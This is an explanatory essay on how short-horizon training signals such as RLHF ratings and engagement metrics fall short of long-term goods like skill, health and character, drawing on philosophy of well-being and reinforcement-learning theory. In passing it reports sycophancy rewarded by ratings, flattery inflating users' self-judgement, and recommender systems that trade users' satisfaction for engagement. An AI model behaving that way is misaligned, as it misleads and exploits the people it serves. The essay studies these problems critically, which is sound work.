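# Short-term optimisation and long-term human goods: health, character and growth as objectives for AI systems

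## What is the gap between short-term optimisation and long-term goods?

Most AI systems that the public uses learn from signals that arrive within seconds or days, such as a click, a rating or a choice between two answers. Health, skill, character and close relationships develop over months or years, and usually take effort before they bring any benefit. A system that gets better at winning clicks and ratings may do nothing for these slower goods, or may gradually weaken them. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act on what people want or need, treat this mismatch as a problem in its own right. The mismatch starts with how developers tell a system what to aim for.

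The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, introduces it with a thermostat. The thermostat reads the temperature of a room, turns the heater on or off, and earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. The rule that hands out the points is the reward function. The total that training tries to push up is the objective, and the number of steps that count towards the total is the horizon. In symbols, training looks for the way of acting that gives the largest expected value of

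r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ)

where s is the situation at each step, a the action, r the reward function and n the horizon (many versions also give later terms less weight). An objective that counts only immediate or very near consequences is myopic. Suppose the heater takes twenty minutes to warm up and the objective covers only the next minute. Switching the heater on then never earns a point, and training never teaches the thermostat to do it.

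Even in this simple case, the temperature stands in for the comfort of the people in the room, which no sensor measures. Nearly every objective in commercial AI contains a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers optimise in place of the one that matters.

### Where the signals come from

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or songs that a platform shows each user, learn from engagement, meaning observed use such as clicks, viewing time and return visits. The company wants to keep people entertained and looking at advertisements, but, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out, that goal is too general to determine which post to show which user next. The ranking algorithm therefore needs a number for every post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues,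 2023) reports that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 used predictions of ten types of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A predicted reply can count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). The design depends on the assumption, stated in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), that behaviour is a useful proxy for what users want, need or value.

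Language models, the systems behind chat assistants, get much of their signal from people who compare answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the three-step recipe that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

1. Contractors write example answers to sample requests, and the language model learns to imitate them.
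2. The language model produces several answers to the same request and contractors rank them. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer.
3. The language model generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used about 33,000 requests for the ranking step. One of the resulting InstructGPT models had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), less than a hundredth as many as the original GPT-3, but the contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's.

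The reward model scores a single reply. Lambert explains that a training episode is usually one request and one answer, so n in the sum above is 1, although developers can model a longer conversation. The contractor who ranks the answers is normally not the person who asked. He judges how a reply reads, and nobody tells him what happened to the person who used it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

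Training practice has changed since 2022. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a continuing cycle in which developers renew the preference data and the reward models, and Lambert now treats RLHF as one part of a longer process. A newer part of that process replaces the reward model with an automatic checker that rewards an answer only when it is verifiably correct. Checkers have worked very well for mathematics and code, but *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that the method does not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. It is hard to verify whether a conversation made the user a better writer, so for that kind of help developers still rely on someone's opinion of the reply.

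### The essay

A woman learning German has an essay due for her evening class tomorrow and asks an AI assistant for help. If the assistant writes the essay, she has a clean page of German in ten seconds and gives it a high rating. The assistant could instead ask her to write a draft, however bad, and then go through her mistakes with her. That would take up most of her evening, and she may well give it a lower rating or switch to a different assistant. But if the practice works, she will write better German in six months than she otherwise would have.

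*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should offer an assistant optimised for long-term well-being, and it names these roles. A concierge does the task, a collaborator thinks it through with the user, and a coach challenges her. The paper objects that training on immediate preference turns every assistant into a concierge, whatever the user has come for. It still considers immediate preference a reasonable objective for summarising, coding and looking things up. The learner would probably agree on another day. If she needs a letter to her landlord by five o'clock, the assistant should just write it.

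### Three faults

Training that leads an assistant to write the essay for someone who wanted to learn can be "too short-term" in three ways. The objective may count too short a period, it may measure the wrong thing, or the right thing may not be observable in time to learn from it. Each fault needs a different fix, and a developer who fixes one can easily leave the others in place.

A short horizon can be a problem even when the measure is perfect. Suppose developers have a perfect test of how well a student writes German unaided, and the objective is her gain on this test by the end of the conversation. An evening of struggling with word order may show no gain by then, so an assistant that made her practise would score no better than one that wrote the essay for her. If she took the same test six months and twenty-five essays later, the assistant that made her practise would score higher.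 Standard RLHF has a short horizon by construction, because its objective doesn't count anything that happens after the reply.

If ratings are again the measure, still over six months, an assistant that writes all twenty-six of her weekly essays collects twenty-six high ratings. If anything, the longer horizon makes things worse, because the concierge's lead over the coach grows with each week counted. Ratings can also reward sycophancy, meaning praise or agreement that the evidence does not justify, and six months of undeserved praise does not teach her German either.

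Social media offers real cases of a wrong measure, some of which don't involve delay. In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the top ten tweets from each person's algorithmic feed, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They showed each person both sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked, yet earlier randomised experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithmic feed keeps people on the platform for longer. Participants judged tweets they had just read, so a short horizon cannot explain the gap between what they used and what they said they wanted.

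Epstein and colleagues found something similar in the autumn of 2024 among 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They asked people about their values and had a language model label the values expressed in posts from their feeds, using a standard list of 19. Posts from followed accounts matched people's own values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the values the algorithm promoted correlated slightly negatively with people's own, at −0.15. The figure was −0.23 for Democrats but only −0.04 for Republicans, and a replication found a very small positive correlation for Republicans. On this evidence, engagement is a poor guide to what people say they value, and for some groups it is negatively related to those values, but a feed built on engagement does not always work against its user's values.

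The remaining problem is that the outcome comes late. Suppose the developers get the period and the measure right, and judge the assistant by how she writes on her own in six months. They then have to wait six months to judge tonight's conversation, and by that time the company may have replaced the model. She may also have changed teachers or spent three weeks in Vienna, and nobody can say which of her hundred conversations with the assistant helped. Working out which earlier action caused a later result is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as the interval grows and more happens in between.

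Spotify has run into the problem with a much shorter delay. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, describe how the company wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to over the following 60 days. Waiting for the full result slows learning badly, because the platform makes an enormous number of recommendations in the meantime, and a newly released show has no 60-day figures at all. Faster signals, such as whether the user listened on the day, reflect the long-term result only imperfectly. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), which studies another recommender system, warns that a fixed signal of this kind also loses its connection with long-term value as users' interests change. Sixty days is a far longer horizon than one click, but Spotify's figures still measure only listening,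 not whether it did the listener any good.

In practice, one fault tends to lead to the others. Developers cannot wait six months for a signal, so they use one they can get immediately, which is a rating of a single reply. In Anderson and colleagues' more technical account, feedback becomes sparse and noisy as horizons grow, and training comes to rely on whatever signal is dense and available. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, worried that the same thing could happen across a whole society, with the pursuit of easily measured goals crowding out more important ones, and things going wrong slowly, without any single disaster.

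### "Alignment myopia"

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, give the most direct recent statement of the problem in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They use "alignment myopia" to mean a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. They think current methods rest on one large assumption, that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them and society over time. To show where this assumption may fail, they divide well-being into four facets and compare what AI offers now with the possible harms of sustained use.

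| Facet | Near-term value | Long-run risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | Less mental effort, faster work, help across a gap in skills | Weaker critical thinking and recall; skills that never develop |
| Social health | Companionship, practice for difficult conversations, less loneliness | Weaker social skills, less patience with other people, withdrawal |
| Affective well-being | Emotional support at any hour, relief from bad feelings | Emotional dependence, lower resilience |
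| Identity and agency | Room to explore who one is without judgement, more confidence | Less trust in oneself, a weaker sense that one's work is one's own |

The essay belongs mostly in the top row but partly in the bottom one, since a person who has handed in twenty-six essays written by an assistant may not feel that any of them are hers. Denton and colleagues also consider the effects of each facet beyond the individual. For example, if most people draw ideas from the same few systems, their ideas may grow more alike.

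The paper collects other people's studies and reports no experiment, and the claims in the right-hand column vary widely in how well they are supported. A year-long study of cancer specialists supports the claim about fading expertise. The suggestion that people who rely on AI answers will contribute less to shared knowledge is speculation, as the paper acknowledges. Denton and colleagues claim that the behaviour current training encourages can worsen the harms they list or make them possible, but they say it is not the only cause. In the essay example, the student has a real deadline, her teacher marks the finished text and not the drafting, and the company that runs the assistant may have its own reasons to keep her coming back. A different training objective would change none of this, and at eleven at night she would still want the essay to be finished.

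"Myopia" is a slightly misleading name, because the history of recommender systems suggests that optimising over a longer period doesn't solve the problem. Denton and colleagues describe how platforms began by optimising for clicks, views and likes, learned that these often diverge from users' longer-term interests, and turned to "long-term value". The platforms then mostly measured long-term value by whether people kept using them, which was much the same measure over a longer period. Denton and colleagues judge that such metrics often fail to address problems like addiction and weakened relationships, or make them worse. An assistant that tracked whether the learner was still a subscriber in six months would repeat the mistake. To do better, its developers would have to define what "more able" means for her and find out whether it is what she wants.

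## Why are health, character and growth hard to state as objectives?

A developer who wants an assistant to leave the German learner "more able" has to define success. That definition depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers have never agreed on. The four main accounts of well-being would each lead the developer to measure something different.

### Four accounts of well-being

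Hedonists think a life goes well insofar as it contains pleasure and not suffering. Desire theorists think it goes well when the person gets what she wants, however she feels about it. Objective-list theorists think several goods, such as knowledge, health and friendship, benefit a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Perfectionists explain such goods by a single idea, that a good life develops and exercises human capacities, such as reasoning and treating other people well.

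| Account | What a developer would measure | What matters in the essay case |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | How she feels, sampled often and for years | Relief tonight, tedious evenings of practice, the later pleasure of speaking German |
| Desire-based | Whether she gets what she wants, once someone has decided which wants count | She wants the essay finished and she wants to learn German |
| Objective-list | A score for each good on the list | Whether she ends up knowing German, and what it costs her in sleep and friendships |
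| Perfectionist | What she can do unaided, and how far she uses it | The practice itself, as well as the German |

Researchers who measure well-being often use lists. VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, use six domains, with two questions on each: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. A rival list, the psychologist Martin Seligman's PERMA, has positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. VanderWeele and Teubner point out that the lists overlap a good deal, but PERMA has no entry for health or character, and the six domains have none for achievement. A student who ruins her sleep to get a degree could therefore score better on PERMA than on the six domains. Questionnaire answers can also change when the good they are meant to measure does not. For example, an assistant that flattered its user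 could raise her opinion of her own character without improving her character.

The Gradient's essay *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* surveys these theories and concludes that developers can proceed without choosing one, since people have always managed to live well without a settled theory. That seems reasonable where the theories agree, as they do about most of ordinary health and friendship. But the essay also holds that human benefit must come down to lived experience, which list theorists and perfectionists deny. Suppose the learner gives up on German, an assistant translates everything for her for the rest of her life, and she is content and no longer wishes she had learned. A hedonist sees no loss if she has as much pleasure either way, and neither does a desire theorist who counts only her present wants. A perfectionist thinks she has missed something, and no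 amount of data about her would settle the disagreement.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want systems to represent well-being as many goods with trade-offs between them, and want users to choose which goals a system pursues. Even a user who knows what she wants would face the difficulties below. Some are difficulties of measurement, which better data could reduce, but others are difficulties of principle that would remain even if the data were perfect.

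### The order of events

The philosopher David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that the value of a life need not match the sum of the person's well-being at each moment. This matters whichever account a developer picks, because the natural next step is to score a person's well-being at each moment and add up the scores, much as training adds up rewards. Velleman describes two lives. One starts with a deprived childhood and years of setbacks and ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. Each moment in one life has a moment of equal well-being in the other, so the totals are the same. He thinks most people would still say the improving life is better.

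A defender of adding up can reply that people who say this haven't accepted the set-up. They may be assuming that the joys of retirement run deeper than a child's, in which case the totals differ. Velleman doubts this, because he expects people to explain their preference by saying that it is better for a life to get better. He also finds it odd that, if we add up, every happy year of childhood raises the lowest value the whole life could end up with, since nobody judges a person's life that way when reading the opening chapters of a biography.

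Another philosopher, Michael Slote, holds that goods late in life count for more. On Velleman's reading, this keeps a sum but adds weights:

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where u is how well-off the person is in each period and w is the weight of that period. Velleman's counterexample is a politician who spends years out of power. In one version he finally wins high office, and in the other he wins the lottery and retires. Suppose that he is equally well-off in both versions, year by year. The u's are then identical and come in the same order, so any formula that uses only the u's must give both lives the same value, whatever the weights. Velleman thinks the values differ, because the election rewards the years of struggle and the lottery makes them superfluous. Pleasure is not the only measure with this trouble. *Welfare over Time and the Case for Holism* (2012) argues that theories which add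 up satisfied desires or achieved aims also give implausible verdicts in some cases.

If Velleman is right, this is a problem in principle for any objective that uses only moment-by-moment scores of well-being. A formula that took the events themselves as input could distinguish the election from the lottery, though somebody would have to specify which sequences of events are better. Some philosophers also defend adding up well-being over time by letting a person's well-being today depend on what happened earlier, so that the year of the election scores higher because of the struggle before it. Velleman resists this because he takes well-being at a moment to be a fact about that moment alone.

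Many long-term goods raise a simpler problem because their value lies in something that builds up over time. People become fit over many runs and fluent over many evenings of study. But a treadmill test can measure fitness and a vocabulary test can measure vocabulary, so the problem is mostly one of measurement.

### Effort before benefit

Take a man recovering from a knee operation whose physiotherapist prescribes twenty sessions of exercises. Say each session costs him one unit of discomfort, the recovered knee is worth forty units, and (to keep the sums easy) he gets nothing unless he completes all twenty. If he finishes, he gains 40 − 20 = 20. If he gives up halfway, he loses 10. With a probability q of finishing, the plan is worth

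20q − 10(1 − q) = 30q − 10

which is positive only if q is above one third. For a patient with a one-in-five chance of finishing, the plan is worth −4, and a shorter programme with a smaller benefit may suit him better. Real exercises usually pay something before the last session, which makes the threshold less sharp.

The value of tonight's session therefore depends on what the patient does next month. An assistant that pushes everyone towards demanding plans will harm the people who were always going to drop out. This value is hard to measure because it requires a forecast of whether the patient will keep going. That forecast is hard to make because the assistant's own encouragement, and any commitment device the patient uses, can affect whether he continues.

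Velleman's work suggests that a system could count later benefits at full weight and still lack some of the prudence it needs. In his view, a person can balance present and future comforts with great care and still be imprudent if she never considers what sort of life they would make. She can also be prudent in choosing a smaller good now over a larger one later, if that makes her life better.

### What nobody can deliver

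Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues as they acquire crafts, by practice. A person becomes a builder by building, and brave by doing brave things. He also remarked that someone can produce correct grammar by luck or at another person's prompting, but knows grammar only when what she produces comes from her own knowledge. The woman who hands in the assistant's essay has produced correct German, but it doesn't come from her own knowledge of the language.

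The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagined a child who plays chess because an adult rewards him with sweets. As long as he wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. Once he wants what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill, cheating doesn't help him, because he can get that only by playing. An assistant can give the learner in the evening class a finished essay and a good mark, which are the equivalent of the sweets, but it cannot do her learning for her.

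How a person comes to have a good matters more for some goods than for others. A drug that lowers blood pressure works whether or not the patient has done anything to deserve it, and few people would think the result worth less if he hadn't. If a pill could teach someone German overnight, she would really know German, even if she had missed whatever is good about working for it. Friendship is at the other extreme. A woman who discovered that an assistant had written every message from her friend for two years would feel, with some justification, that she hadn't been corresponding with anyone.

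An AI system cannot, in principle, deliver friendship or character to a person, but it can help the person develop them. A coach, for example, can make practice more effective without doing any of it. The objective therefore has to take account of who did the work, which a finished text doesn't show. VanderWeele and Teubner note that a tool for statistical analysis and a chatbot that solves homework may run on nearly identical algorithms, but they expect the first to be useful and the second to impede learning.

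### Goods that escape a direct aim

The social theorist Jon Elster called some states essentially by-products, meaning that they come about only as a side effect of things people do for other reasons. Sleep is one example. A man who orders himself to fall asleep will probably stay awake. Spontaneity is another, since nobody can be spontaneous by trying to be. Confidence in a foreign language may work similarly, because a learner who keeps checking whether she sounds confident is paying attention to herself instead of listening to the other person.

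Elster's point applies mainly to people who want such a state for themselves. Someone else can often aim at it successfully. A teacher who wants a shy student to relax might ask her to explain the way to the station from a map, and she forgets to be nervous while she works out the directions. Developers could likewise judge an assistant by how confident its students become. Confidence can therefore be an objective in principle, but the assistant may have to keep the score hidden from the student. That is hard to reconcile with Laukkonen and colleagues' demand that users choose and authorise the goals themselves. A student could perhaps agree to the goal in September and not look at the figures until June.

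### When growth changes the judge

Callard's *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017) distinguishes two ways of improving oneself. A self-cultivator acquires skills or habits that serve what she already values, as when someone learns German to get a job in Vienna. An aspirant acquires new values through her own work, as when someone tries to come to love German poetry, which now mostly bores her. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) introduces a special kind of reason to explain how an aspirant can act rationally. She knows that her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it.

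A system that learns from ratings has difficulty serving aspirants, because a learner's low rating for a poem expresses the taste she is trying to outgrow. The problem may be smaller than Callard makes it. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of her book *Aspiration*, objects that she describes aspirants as respecting their pursuits without any actual desire to engage in them. Most people who take up poetry presumably enjoy a line here and there from the start, which gives a system something to learn from. Callard herself also describes the change as gradual. Thomason's review of *Aspiration* explains that people who decide to become parents have usually imagined being parents and spent time with other people's children.

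L. A. Paul is more pessimistic about what people can find out in advance. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they care about. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, illustrates this with an offer to become a vampire. Existing vampires all recommend it, but no human can know what it is like, and the bite itself may be what makes vampires recommend it. Her real-life example is having a first child. A developer who asks users afterwards whether an assistant changed them for the better has roughly the same problem, because the assistant may have changed the values they use to judge.

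The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* collects replies from the many philosophers who think Paul exaggerates how little people can know. Someone who helped bring up a much younger brother, for example, already knows something about parenthood. A person may also know that an experience is good without knowing what it is like: if everyone who looks into a mystery box comes away pleased, it makes sense to look. Paul answers that many people decide whether to have children by considering what it would be like for them, and that relying on other people's reports leaves this out. According to a review of her book *Transformative Experience*, her solution is that a woman should ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like, instead of whether she would enjoy it.

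Even a woman who could foresee everything would have to decide whose values count, those she has now or those she will have later. Richard Pettigrew proposes that she treat the choice as a group decision by her past, present and future selves. In the simplest form, each outcome gets a weighted average of the values those selves would give it. Leave the past self out for a moment, and suppose the woman now scores parenthood at 3 out of 10 and a life without children at 6. As a parent she would score parenthood at 9, and without children she would go on scoring that life at 6. With a weight of 0.4 on the present self and 0.6 on the future one, parenthood comes to

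0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.6

and beats the 6. If the weights change places, it comes to 5.4 and loses.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew argues that a person making a decision has something like a moral duty to give some weight to her future selves, because the decision affects them, and to her past selves, because they may have made sacrifices to put her where she is. Paul has objected that this treats a person's future self like a stranger whose interests she must take into account. Paul also doubts that anyone can put the values assigned by different selves on a common scale. Pettigrew has a method for matching the scales, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether it succeeds is an open question.

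Surveys of new parents would help a developer forecast how people's values change, but they can't supply the weights, because choosing those is a matter of principle rather than measurement. Asking the woman herself would give only her present self's answer. A system that can influence her could also raise the average by turning her into someone who is easily pleased.

### Commitment

Suppose the learner has time for either German or the cello and cannot say which would be better. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par" rather than exactly equal. If they were equal, finding a slightly better cello teacher would settle the choice, and it doesn't. Chang argues that the learner can then commit herself to German, say, and that the commitment gives her a reason to study it that she did not have before.

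If Chang is right, a system that studied this woman before she made up her mind could not find the fact it needs, because that fact would not exist yet. The difficulty would therefore be one of principle, and asking her more questions or watching her for longer would not help.

Critics worry that this view makes reasons too easy to create, since nobody can acquire a reason to do something foolish just by deciding to do it. Chang answers that commitment creates reasons only where the other reasons do not settle the choice. A sceptic can also say that the woman preferred German all along and her commitment merely showed it, in which case the system has only a measurement problem. Velleman has an example that weakens the sceptic's objection. A man in a troubled marriage wants to make it work and wants just as strongly to start again with someone else, but for ten years he acts only on the first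 wish. Velleman thinks it is better for him if the marriage succeeds, because he has put his efforts into it. If so, what someone has worked for affects what is good for her, and a system could not infer what is good for her from the strength of her desires at the start.

### When the number replaces the value

Metrics can also change the person they measure. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes two friends of a relative of Nguyen's who planned a European holiday around the step counts on their Fitbit wristbands and wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking. Nguyen defines value capture as what happens when someone has rich or half-formed values, her surroundings offer a simplified version of them (often a number), and that version comes to dominate her decisions without being adjusted to her own case. He takes a larger example from the sociologists Wendy Espeland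 and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* ranked American law schools, applicants often had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most just tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could.

People can use a proxy without value capture. Someone who wants to feel better in her body can aim at a step count for a few months, then ask whether she does feel better, and drop the target if she doesn't. Value capture can also be voluntary. Nguyen accepts that people buy Fitbits, or learn languages on Duolingo, because they know that points will get them to do things they would otherwise put off. He objects that ready-made values often fit badly. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. Because he was willing to question the scale, he started to look for elegant climbs and to do them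 delicately, and he came home from climbing trips restored and happy.

Capture can make a poor objective look like a good one. If a language app counts consecutive days of practice and a learner comes to care about her 200-day streak, she will rate the app more highly for protecting it, whether or not her German improves. A survey of her values might not reveal the change, because she would still say that she wants to speak German. Nguyen calls it "application capture" when people describe their values as before but use the metric to judge whether they are living up to them.

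Better tests would reduce the damage, so the difficulty is partly one of measurement. But a developer comparing two versions of an assistant across a million learners needs a score that means the same thing for all of them, and Nguyen objects to that uniformity. One learner wants to read Rilke and another to talk to her mother-in-law. An assistant that scored each of them by her own standard would serve them better, but its developer would find it much harder to tell whether a new version was an improvement.

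## Can a reward function represent goods that build up slowly?

Suppose the developer and the learner have agreed on what good German means for her, and a test can measure it. The developer still has to turn "she will write better in six months" into rewards that training can add up. This is possible for many goods that build up slowly, if distant rewards get enough weight and the system has the right information about the past.

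Researchers usually describe such problems as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. There is a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, however the system got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

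r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Since the discount factor γ is normally a little below 1, each extra step of delay shrinks the weight of a reward. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is ten steps at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at γ = 0.99. Rewards much further away than that hardly affect the total.

### The price of an hour's practice

Suppose an hour of German practice takes 1 unit of effort from the learner today and returns 0.02 units a day for the next 200 days. She gets back 4 units in total without discounting, or 0.02 × (γ + γ² + … + γ²⁰⁰) units with a daily discount factor of γ.

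| γ per day | Effective horizon | Discounted benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 days | 0.18 | −0.82 |
| 0.98 | 50 days | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 1.71 | +0.71 |

The practice is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.981. The learner is the same in every row, so a small change in a technical setting decides whether the assistant should encourage her to practise. Pitis (2019) gives a similar warning in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, where raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 adds more than 10% to the value of a constant, endless stream of rewards. He also points out that researchers adopted a fixed discount for practical reasons, and that nobody had established that it suits human preferences in general. A constant γ does at least keep plans consistent from day to day, unlike present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever happens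 now.

The same γ has a very different effect when a step is a message instead of a day. If the learner and her assistant exchange 50 messages a day, a γ of 0.99 per message comes to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, per day. The value of the practice drops from 1.71 to 0.03. For the practice to be worthwhile, γ per message would have to be above about 0.9996, an effective horizon of roughly 2,600 messages. On a feed where she scrolls past 500 posts a day, γ per post would have to be above 0.99996.

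Recommender systems have often used far shorter horizons. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) mentions two earlier systems that made one recommendation per step and had discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9. These factors give effective horizons of about two and ten recommendations.

### Skill as a stock

The example fixes the 200 days of benefit in advance, but real skill grows with practice and fades without it. Let k be the learner's skill at the start of a day, and let p be 1 if she practises that day and 0 if she doesn't. Her skill the next morning is

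k′ = (1 − d)k + p

where d is the fraction she forgets each day. The day's reward is

r = bk − cp

where b is the daily benefit of one unit of skill and c is the cost of practising. Keep b at 0.02 and c at 1, and let d be 0.005, so that unused skill halves in about 138 days. An hour of practice still returns 4 units in total, but over a third of that now arrives after day 200. The discounted benefit is bγ/(1 − γ(1 − d)), which comes to 1.32 at γ = 0.99, and practice breaks even at about γ = 0.985. If she forgot 2% or more a day, no discount factor below 1 would justify the hour.

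In the same model, when the assistant writes the essay for her, p is 0 and her skill declines slightly, however good the text is.

For this to work, the state has to include k. If the state contains only the messages on the screen, two learners who type the same request put the system in the same state, even if one has practised for months. The benefit bk depends on that practice, so no function of the state and action can calculate it. Once the state includes k, that number holds everything about the past that the reward needs, and an ordinary reward function can express the good. Fitness works in much the same way. Trust between friends might need a different rule for k′, since it grows over many small occasions and one betrayal can destroy it.

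*Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) uses a stock of this kind to model a person's satisfaction with a recommender system. The system can recommend "Chocolate", which is immediately appealing, or "Kale", which is less appealing but better for the user's engagement over time. Each Kale item adds 1 to a running total and each Chocolate item subtracts 1, with items counting for less as they age. Satisfaction rises with the total along an S-shaped curve, and a more satisfied user engages more with later recommendations. The best policy recommends Kale when satisfaction is low and Chocolate once it is high enough.

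In that model the reward is engagement, so satisfaction matters only because it produces engagement later. The system builds satisfaction up and then sacrifices it for engagement. The same could happen to a learner's skill if the developer added it to the state but kept rewarding engagement. If skill matters for its own sake, it has to be in the reward as well.

### Averages and variable discounts

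A developer who doesn't want to choose γ can maximise the average reward per day over an endless future. In the skill model, a learner who practises every day approaches a stock of 200 units of skill, where she forgets as much each day as she gains. Her daily reward is then 4, minus 1 for practising, so her long-run average is 3. A learner who never practises averages 0. However, no finite period affects this average, so an assistant could waste the learner's first ten years without lowering its score.

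Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, use a comparison that avoids this. They prefer one policy to another if, from some point on, its expected running total is never lower. The wasted decade would count against the assistant, because its total would never catch up.

Another option is to let the discount vary. Pitis imagines an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back up. The designer values a walk along the low path at 100, the middle path at 0 and the high path at 50, and assigns values to several routes that include jumps. These values don't look irrational. But with a fixed discount factor of γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the jumping routes make the low path worth −30 and the middle path −20, so the middle path wrongly ranks above the low one. Pitis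 proves that this happens for every fixed γ below 1.

Starting from seven conditions on rational preference, he derives a more flexible formula:

value of an action = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected value of what follows

Here the discount Γ depends on the state and the action. It can be above 1 at some steps, as long as the future is discounted in the long run. A variable discount also solves the problem with messages, because the developer could set Γ to 1 between messages and 0.99 overnight. The discount over a day would then be the same whether the learner sent five messages or fifty.

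### Goals that depend on the past

Some goals are hard to express as a reward function, whatever the discount. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that in some environments no Markov reward function can express a given task. One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the agent's position, no reward function makes all four of these policies, one for each direction, better than every other policy.

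A version with lessons shows why. An assistant gives a morning lesson and an evening lesson every day, and each can be a drill or a conversation. The developer wants one of each, in either order, but the state records only which lesson it is. Write D₁ and C₁ for the total discounted reward from always choosing a drill or a conversation in the morning, and D₂ and C₂ for the same choices in the evening. The two acceptable policies are worth

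D₁ + C₂ and C₁ + D₂

and the two unacceptable ones are worth

D₁ + D₂ and C₁ + C₂

Each pair adds up to the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both be worth more than the unacceptable ones.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. They generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible, and the expressible share fell as the policies in a set became less alike. These are toy environments with arbitrary goals, so the percentages don't carry over to real assistants. But a developer who accepts that people can live well in many different ways has a goal that covers dissimilar policies, and goals of that kind were the least often expressible.

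The lesson problem disappears if the state also records what happened in the morning. The evening reward can then be higher for whichever kind of lesson she hasn't had. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a general method. A reward machine is a small set of internal states that the system moves between as events happen, with a different reward rule in each. In one example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state where nothing earns a reward. Picking up the coffee moves it to a state where reaching the office earns one point, and breaking a decoration ends the task with no reward. The reward depends on the order of events, but it is Markov again once the machine's state is part of the system's state.

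A similar machine could reward an assistant for correcting an essay only after the learner has written a draft. A machine with a state for each session could check whether the physiotherapy patient has completed all twenty sessions. But a reward machine cannot count without an upper limit, so a quantity that builds up, such as skill, is better represented as a number in the state.

### The conditions for a reward to exist

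The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, holds that maximising an expected sum of rewards can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues work out exactly which goals fit. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and list five conditions. Four of them are standard in decision theory:

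- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing both options with the same chance of something else never changes which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in value, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Any goal that meets these four conditions has a reward function, but the reward may depend on the whole history. The fifth condition makes the reward Markov. It requires that putting an event t before any two continuations multiplies the difference in their value by a number γ(t), which depends only on t. An earlier event can therefore shrink a difference between two futures, but it cannot create one.

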